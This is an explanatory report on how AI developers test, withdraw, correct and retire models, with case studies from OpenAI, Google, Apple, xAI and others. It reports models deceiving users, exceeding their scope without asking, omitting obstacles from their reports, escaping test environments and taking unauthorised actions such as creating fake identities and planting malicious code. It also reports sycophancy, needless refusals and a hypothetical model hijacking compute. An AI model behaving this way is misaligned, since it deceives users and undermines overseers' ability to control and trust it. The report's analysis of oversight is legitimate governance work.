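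People also need practice at responding. In 2025 OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority to focus on continuous testing of its safeguards. This testing can show whether a monitor raises an alert, but not necessarily whether the staff who receive it know what to do.

The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape restricted environments during internal testing. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

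### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the October release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

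Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in some ways but had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what a user had asked without checking first. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

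These two faults are worse together. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing program, and the agent changes security settings without permission. The programmer can reverse the change if the agent reports it, but if the agent reports only that the program now works, the settings may stay changed for months.

Training the model to be more cautious can also make it give up at the first obstacle. Jain described this as a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". The trade-off makes it hard to set a pass mark. Jain's quoted statements don't include one, and the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception as such, although it counts good alignment as a possible safeguard. Jain explained the decision in public, but the framework gave the final decision to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated.

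In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for a decision that was likely to hurt it. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects others to dismiss the cancellation as publicity, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Refusing to release GPT-6.1 avoided adding a more deceptive model, but it left GPT-6 Astra on sale and did not make it any safer. On the day of the cancellation, the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had deceived developers with fake identities and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

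OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so the cancellation didn't waste all the work. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent made these omissions much rarer.

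The episode shows that OpenAI will cancel a planned launch when it dislikes the test results, but it had a replacement within about two months. A cancellation that left the company without a new model for a year would be a much harder test of its decision-making.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Outsiders can't check these procedures by questioning the model.

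On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms of these agreements.

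| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms of the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. They need OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell them |
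| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December. It can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information. In Apollo Research's case, it can't ask for them simply because a finding is unfavourable, but its redactions can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) therefore treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Readers would at least learn that something was missing and how it affected the conclusions.

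The restriction on Transluce is more serious. The prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack was an internal-only model, and if Transluce found a similar danger in another such model, it could not publish the result. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so the committee could act on a finding that the public never sees.

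Transluce accepts no payment for the work, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board committee.

Critics say this is far from what Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who want to report something without a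 manager's knowledge.

OpenAI answers that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, thinks the four organisations are good choices and is glad the programme exists, but he thinks Altman has not met his promise.

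### Whether a developer should decide alone

None of these assessors can stop a release. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right about GPT-6.1 Astra, but he also thinks no private company should make such a decision. A developer has strong financial reasons to offer the best model, and even if OpenAI behaves responsibly, a competitor that is behind may not. Jackson distrusts OpenAI in particular because it repeatedly failed to contain its models and took weeks to tell the Australian government that its agents had accessed medical data. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London quoted by Sunil, also objects that companies rather than regulators decide what is safe.

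Defenders of the companies can reply that only the developer has the necessary information in time. OpenAI knew GPT-6.1's test results before anyone outside the company did. No government official could investigate an alert from an unreleased model within 30 minutes, and an official who first had to learn how the training system worked might make the wrong decision.

This is a good argument for letting a developer stop something without asking permission, but a much weaker one for letting the developer release something alone, because a release can usually wait a few days for a second opinion. Outsiders have also found important things that developers missed or could not know. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and the UK institute found worrying behaviour in GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had approved it for release.

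Suppose a developer and an outside body would each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can refuse a release, only 4% of dangerous models get through. But more safe models are also refused. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them, together they reject 19%. The benefit depends on the mistakes being independent, and an outside body that sees only the developer's own test results will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes. Access inside the company therefore matters even to a regulator with the power to refuse.

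OpenAI wants others to share the decision, at least in part. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed safety standards for all developers. Each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed level of ability. The company says its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

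Time is less of an obstacle if outsiders help set the rules before anyone has seen the test results. They could agree with a developer on which honesty tests a model must pass and with what score. The developer could then apply the rules within hours, and assessors could check its work later. If OpenAI had published a pass mark before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could have seen how far the model fell short, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard two months later.

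## Withdrawing or restricting a product after release

Even a strict pass mark will let some faults reach customers. The developer then has to decide how much of the product to withdraw, and the most drastic choice is to switch everything off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of corrections for hosted models and a procedure, adapted from cybersecurity, for using them.

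### From a blocked account to a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five groups: limits on who can use a model, limits on how often they can use it, limits on its abilities, limits on the purposes it can be used for, and shutdown. The table separates temporary from permanent shutdown and adds rollback, which O'Brien and colleagues treat mainly as a substitute to offer customers while the faulty model is unavailable.

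| Correction | Example | Who loses something |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking an account, or keeping access only for an approved list | The people shut out |
| Limits on frequency | A cap on prompts per hour | Heavy users and automated systems |
| Limits on abilities or tools | Filtering answers, or switching off web browsing or fine-tuning | Customers who rely on that ability |
| Limits on uses | A ban on high-stakes uses such as driving a car | Customers in those fields |
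| Rollback | Everyone gets last month's version | Customers whose products need the new one |
| Suspension | No access until an independent review approves the model's return | Everyone, for a time |
| Permanent shutdown | Deleting the model | Everyone |

A developer can reverse a change for most users while keeping it for approved customers. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts because users have asked for it, and nobody has thought of the old cap as a safeguard. The higher cap makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services.

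A developer can make narrow corrections only if it knows where the danger is coming from. In another scenario, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a different company's hosted model. That company considers keeping access open for trusted customers but cuts off everyone, because the attackers could break into the trusted accounts.

The table lists measures roughly from narrow to broad, but a narrow measure can disrupt a customer more than a broad one. For example, if a developer reduces the amount of text its model can take in at once, any application that sends longer prompts will stop working. A day's suspension might be easier for that application's owner to bear.

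### What has to be ready beforehand

The procedure has four parts: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation takes the most work, because the other three depend on things nobody can produce during an emergency.

During preparation, the developer lists the ways its model could cause serious harm and chooses a trigger and a response for each. For example, the trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The response might be an emergency meeting, after which safety-critical customers keep the model and all other customers get the previous generation. This works only if the developer has kept the older model ready to serve those customers at short notice.

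Customers need a fallback too. A power company might go back to ordinary software or human operators. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such plans and to give the developer a clear right to restrict the model. Otherwise, a contract can discourage the developer from suspending it. A developer that promises 99.9% availability can be offline for only 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A one-day suspension would reduce availability to 96.7%, and the developer might owe its customers compensation for every further hour offline. The paper therefore recommends exceptions for emergencies.

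The plan must also name who may act. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a defective product from sale. O'Brien and colleagues don't say exactly how an AI company should divide this authority, but one of their scenarios shows why it matters. At 1 a.m., a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. By 5 a.m., the night team has concluded that there was a hack but doesn't know who or what is behind it. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader checks the plan, sees that no further permission is needed and shuts the model down. Someone who had never rehearsed the decision might well have spent an hour making phone calls, so the paper recommends training staff for likely, severe and unforeseen events.

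Monitoring requires thresholds, and the same scenario shows how easily one can be too loose. An automatic limit, like the rollback triggers in a canary release, suspends most access when users mark 3% of replies as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the replies, and the rest go to software. When 15% of replies are wrong, users can complain about at most 1.5% of the total. If the limit is based on complaints as a share of all replies, it takes effect only once 30% of replies are wrong, even if users report every bad one they see. A much stricter limit would cause too many false alarms, so the paper suggests low thresholds for mild responses, such as filtering, and high ones for shutdown.

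To withdraw or restrict a product, staff first contain the harm, for example by disabling an account, and then remove its cause, which may mean retraining the model. They need an up-to-date list of which customers to warn first, as well as contacts at government agencies and at other developers whose models might have the same fault.

The developer needs a rule about who can approve the product's return and on what evidence, preferably including tests by outsiders. It also has to settle refunds and find out why its original tests missed the fault. Some models should never return because the developer may have no reliable way to fix them, for example if they seek power whenever they have internet access.

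### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, but OpenAI had an earlier version it could return to. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

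OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies on several measures, called reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

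The update then did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

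The A/B test had little chance of catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model partly to earn better ratings. People did like the update, and a test with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident of that. OpenAI would have learned more by describing plainly terrible plans to the model and counting how often it approved of them, which requires no users.

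OpenAI began the rollout of its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the effect, and on Monday they started restoring the previous model. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying ones, according to a Sam Altman post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Having a range of corrections lets a developer use a quick partial one to gain time for a slower complete one, as OpenAI did here.

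OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce small updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI seems to have kept the first promise, since it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over deception and a tendency to exceed instructions.

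### Google's images of people and Apple's news summaries

When the Gemini chatbot's new image generator went wrong in February 2024, Google had no earlier version to restore. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes, both side effects of measures meant to prevent offence. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce players of only one ethnicity, but the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

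Gemini's image generator had been available for about three weeks when its historically inaccurate pictures spread online. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the pictures often left out white people. That same week, on 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people but left the rest of the image generator on.

Google used a staged release to bring back Gemini's images of people. It announced their return on 28 August, six months after the pause, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company had a new image model, better tests and clearer rules, and had asked people to attack the feature before its return. Subscribers and business customers got it first, starting in English, and 9to5Google reported that free users had to wait longer.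 The feature would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors.

Apple's fault was more ordinary. Its iPhones used AI to condense several notifications into one, and sometimes produced false headlines under a news organisation's logo. BBC readers received one saying that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (Advanced Television, 2025) reports that another named the winner of a darts championship before the final.

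The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024 about errors in Apple's AI-generated news summaries. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't respond until January, when it offered to label the summaries more clearly as AI-written. Critics said this was not enough, because a labelled summary could still be false. In mid-January, Apple announced that it would switch off the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

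Even then, most people had to wait, because Apple turned the summaries off through a software update. Developers and enthusiasts tested that update for weeks before everyone else got it, according to Android Authority. Anyone who put off installing it would have kept the faulty summaries, which come from a small model on the phone itself, as Willison (2024) noted when the BBC complained. A developer whose product runs on customers' devices therefore needs to build in a remote switch before release if it wants to act as fast as OpenAI did.

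The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said Apple should not restore the feature until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, which no current language model could guarantee. Apple restored it with improvements but without that guarantee. AppleInsider reported that the summaries returned in a test version for developers in July 2025, with a warning in red text that they might change a headline's meaning. They reached all users with iOS 26 that September.

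### The limits on Grok's image editing

xAI's correction was much more reluctant. In late December 2025, users of X found that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, some 23,000 of them of children. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* works out the second figure as one image every 41 seconds.

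The estimate comes from a sample that researchers classified with an AI tool, counting pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. They didn't look at the prompts, so they could not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok had invented, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes all 3 million as non-consensual, which the method cannot establish. But the harm would still be very serious if the true figures were a tenth as large.

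On 2 January, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that xAI had said nothing for days. A circulating "apology" was text that Grok had generated at a user's request. On 9 January, xAI limited image editing to paying users. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company wanted to stop anonymous abuse. A payment does make a user easier to trace, but paying users could still do everything that had caused the outcry.

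On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked all users from editing real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account. It also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal. If xAI had switched off all image editing at the end of 2 January, it would have prevented more than 1.6 million of the images in the estimate, assuming they were spread evenly over the 11 days.

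It isn't clear how well the block worked. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several reports the next day that people could still use Grok to undress subjects. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found such images still on xAI's platform. These images may have been made before the block, so they don't prove that it failed, but they do show that xAI had not finished containing the harm.

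Much of the preparation seems to have been missing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. X had also published three annual risk assessments under EU law without mentioning Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

### The four cases compared

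| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Gemini, 2024 | Apple, 2025 | Grok, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Flattery and encouragement of anger or impulsive acts | Inaccurate and offensive pictures, needless refusals | False headlines under news organisations' logos | Sexualised images of real people, including children |
| How the company learned of it | User feedback and its own monitoring | Pictures that spread online | Complaints from the BBC and others | Press reports and public outcry |
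| Time to reversal | 3 days from release to the first correction, 5 to full rollback | About 3 weeks from release, but within days of the outcry | About a month from the BBC's complaint to the announcement, longer for most phones | 12 days from the first reports to the paid-only limit, 17 to the announced block |
| What it withdrew | The whole update | Images of people | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | Some edits of real people, with other limits by country |
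| Return | The old version, at once | After 6 months, for subscribers first | After 8 months, with a warning | No announced return of the blocked edits |

Severity does not determine how fast companies act. xAI had the most severe problem, but it took more than three times as long to announce its block as OpenAI took to withdraw a model that was too agreeable. OpenAI's circumstances better explain its speed. Its staff were watching the new version closely, they controlled the servers, and they could easily return to an older model that users already knew.

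Google and Apple could not restore an older version of a new feature, so they removed the part that was causing trouble. This was reasonable in both cases because the rest of the product worked without it. However, repairing a fault can take most of a year, even if switching it off takes only an afternoon. The long absence of the removed parts suggests why a company might try a label or a fee first.

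The four times aren't strictly comparable, because they start from different events. Gemini's three weeks include a period when Google may not have known how bad the pictures were. Apple knew of the false headlines for weeks before it acted. The time since a company learned of the fault matters more for judging its willingness to withdraw a product, while the time since release matters more to the people harmed.

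### Why companies hesitate, and what might help

Withdrawing a product costs a company sales, and its customers may not come back. Suppose a ten-day suspension would cost a developer $30 million in sales and prevent $100 million of harm to other people. If the developer expects to pay for only 10% of that harm, suspending the product saves it $10 million and costs it $30 million, so it has a financial reason to keep the product on the market.

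O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could make companies liable if they fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. In the example, the developer would do better to suspend the product once it had to pay for more than 30% of the harm. Companies could also form an insurance pool, as shipowners do, to cover part of the losses from a withdrawal. If the pool repaid half the lost sales, that threshold would fall to 15%. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a pool would need rules against free riders. It would also have to refuse claims from members that had skipped their own safety tests, or it would reward careless releases.

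Withdrawing a product is harder when customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, in 2022 after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that nobody had yet built much on either, and worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models that have become part of other products. The later cases provide little evidence about this, because three involved features that few businesses can have relied on, and OpenAI had a good substitute for the fourth. A developer that had to withdraw a model from hospitals and banks, with no safe older version, would face a much harder choice. The proposed remedies are the fallback plans and contract terms described above, along with refunds and an honest explanation. But some customers will agree to keep a backup system and then neglect it, so a developer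 would have to ask them to test it occasionally.

The hardest obstacle to overcome is that rivals may carry on, the same worry that led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. O'Brien and colleagues say competition can also tempt developers to play down risks before release and trust that they can correct any problems later. They recommend that developers share information about incidents through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and think international rules may also be necessary. Sharing information helps when a rival doesn't know that its model has the same fault, but not when the rival knows and doesn't care. A government order could bind every company at once, though the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 applied to only one developer's models.

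All these remedies assume that the company sees the fault as a problem. Vergnolle argues that xAI chose to leave safeguards out of Grok for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, refunds and insurance would have made no difference, because xAI would have been giving up something it wanted to sell. Of the proposals, only liability and regulation would then have much effect. As of 3 December 2026, the European Commission had not announced the outcome of its investigation into Grok.

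### Failures that never become cases

These four products became well known because their faults were easy to see. Anyone could post a screenshot of a false headline, for example. Many faults are harder to see, and researchers found one of these after Apple restored its news summaries.

A month after the feature returned, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reported that the summaries seemed more accurate and that its writer had found no new controversies. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, later tested Apple's model on 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, usually one that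 matched a stereotype. A Google model a third of its size invented one 6% of the time.

Nobody could detect this bias from a single notification, since a summary that mentions someone's ethnicity may be accurate. The pattern appears only across hundreds of summaries, and each user sees just their own. AI Forensics tested the model on constructed texts, so its figures don't measure how often real news alerts were biased. But they show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a repaired feature works well.

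Even a suspicious user would not notice some other faults. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run on its contractors' chats for almost a year, and those chats would have looked normal to anyone who wasn't asking about weapons.

Famous withdrawals are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often companies correct their errors. Suppose companies release 100 faulty updates. Twenty produce shocking results that people share, and the companies reverse 18 of those. The other 80 do subtler harm, and the companies reverse 8. Someone who studied only the publicised cases would conclude that companies reverse 90% of faulty updates, when the true figure is 26%.

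When engineers roll back a bad update while it is still a canary, there is usually no scandal or news story, so the record also omits the most successful corrections. Companies could fill part of this gap by publishing how many updates they reverse, at what stage and why. Incident databases such as the OECD's can't, because they depend on someone recognising and reporting a failure. Routine outside tests of products already on sale would find some of the rest. AI Forensics needed no special permission for its study. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the group ran more than 10,000 summaries through an interface that Apple offers to outside developers.

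## Retiring models and features

Retirement is planned, announced in advance and meant to be permanent, and the product may have nothing wrong with it. A company that withdraws a faulty product, by contrast, usually hopes to bring back a better version. Retirement is also far more common than emergency withdrawal. In early December 2026, OpenAI listed about 30 models and variants due to shut down by April 2027.

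Developers announce a model's shutdown in advance, which gives customers time to move to something else. The model is "deprecated" after the announcement, while it still works, and "retired" once it has been shut down.

### How much notice customers get

The table compares the notice developers promise to businesses that build on their models. Its sources are OpenAI's list, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*.

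| Service | Notice before shutdown |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image generators. Previews may get only two weeks. Safety or legal compliance can shorten any of these |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google's Gemini API | An "earliest" shutdown date for each stable model, about a year after release for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
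| Google Cloud | The period in its terms of service. One software module got a year |

An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised more than the current one, offering at least six months' notice and guaranteeing each new model for at least a year. In June 2025, Anthropic told customers that it would retire Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. On 23 November 2026, it told customers that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. A bank that needs ten weeks to validate a new model would have to start before the announcement to finish in that time.

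OpenAI doesn't always give the notice its policy requires. It gave six months' notice before ending GPT-5 in the API, but only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without stating a reason in the list.

A company can also retire a feature in stages. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for self-service fine-tuning. In July it shut out organisations that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model, and in January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new training. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. Fewer customers will therefore depend on the feature by the time anyone loses something they use daily.

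### Pinned versions and what breaks

A business can call a model by an alias, which the developer may later point at a newer version, or by a pinned name, which always refers to the same version. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains the choice for people who run websites. Pinning prevents unexpected changes to the model, but not faults in the software that serves it. It works only until the developer retires the pinned version.

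Retiring a model can cause obvious failures in software that depends on it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026. Make, which lets customers link software services into automatic workflows, had warned that any workflow still using those models would fail (Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Even customers who switch in time can get errors, because Anthropic's newer models reject a custom "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, which many older programs send with every request.

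A replacement that behaves slightly differently can do more damage because nothing stops working. Suppose an insurer uses a model to score each claim's urgency from 1 to 10 and sends those above 7 to senior staff. If the old model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, about 16% of claims go to senior staff. If the new model scores half a point lower on average, only about 11% do. About a third of the claims that the old model would have sent to senior staff now wait in the ordinary queue without triggering an error message.

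OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. The insurer would also have to compare how its own software handles each model's results. Some customers must first find a replacement model. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reports that Microsoft's schedule listed a successor for only nine of the 29.

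Developers can avoid failures by sending requests for a retired model to a newer one. Google announced automatic routing for some Gemini models on 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. This suits a hobby project whose owner doesn't read emails about retirements. For a medical product, an error may be safer than answers from a model that nobody has tested for that use.

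### Retirement for cost and retirement for harm

Most retirements save money or effort. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. OpenAI told API customers that it was shutting down older models to improve reliability and simplify their choice of model, according to a *Deprecation notice* reposted on its developer forum. If keeping a model ready costs $2 million a month, that is $2 per user for a model with a million users and $2,000 per user for one with 1,000.

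Harmful features need a different retirement timetable, because the harm continues during the notice period. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring people's emotions, age, gender and some other attributes from their faces. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that experts didn't agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences about emotions might not carry over between regions and groups, and that inferring them raised privacy concerns. New customers lost access immediately, but existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft kept the technology for limited uses such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

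A year was a long time for Microsoft to keep selling inferences whose scientific basis it doubted, but turning away new customers first at least kept the problem from growing. Amazon and Google continued to offer similar features. In February 2025 the EU banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban applied to Microsoft's competitors too.

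Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, moved faster. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, with plans to lower the limit over the following weeks, and then removed them. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories with the characters.

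The gradual limit was a compromise between two harms. If the chats were dangerous, it left some teenagers exposed to them for nearly four more weeks. But an overnight ban could have hurt those who relied on a character for comfort, and later research found that the loss greatly distressed some users. The daily limit was also the same for all users, so a teenager who chatted for 20 minutes a day would have noticed nothing until the ban, while one who chatted for six hours would have lost most of that time on the first day.

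### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. Willison noted at the time that people who relied on it for personal advice had lost it without warning. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised plenty of notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

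That notice came on 29 January 2026 and lasted 15 days. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had gained the warmth and creativity users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although some business customers kept it in customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises.

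The complaint about notice is fair. Developers who used the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through the API had about three months to prepare, according to VentureBeat, while people who used it in ChatGPT had two weeks. The ChatGPT users also had no equivalent version to switch to, because OpenAI never published a pinned copy of the later versions used in ChatGPT and the API offered only older ones.

It is less clear whether OpenAI retired GPT-4o because of its cost or because of harm to users. The announcement mentions no danger. But OpenAI had rolled back the flattering update in April 2025, had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and had presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy reliance. If harm was a reason, OpenAI should have told users. However, OpenAI planned to keep selling pinned versions to developers until January 2027, 11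 months after the consumer retirement, which would be odd if it thought the model was too dangerous to offer.

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaign to save GPT-4o that was still going eight months after the model's removal. In October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. The supporter argued that OpenAI was calling the model obsolete while treating it as too valuable to release. Publishing the weights would add little to what attackers can do, since much stronger open models exist, but OpenAI could never correct the published copies of a model known to flatter vulnerable people.

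OpenAI met similar protests in November 2026 when it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Some users called the model's replacement inferior, as others had called GPT-5.

### What studies found about attachment and distress

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief. This suggests that keeping the old model available would have reduced the political anger more than the grief. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the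 sample represents committed protesters better than ordinary users.

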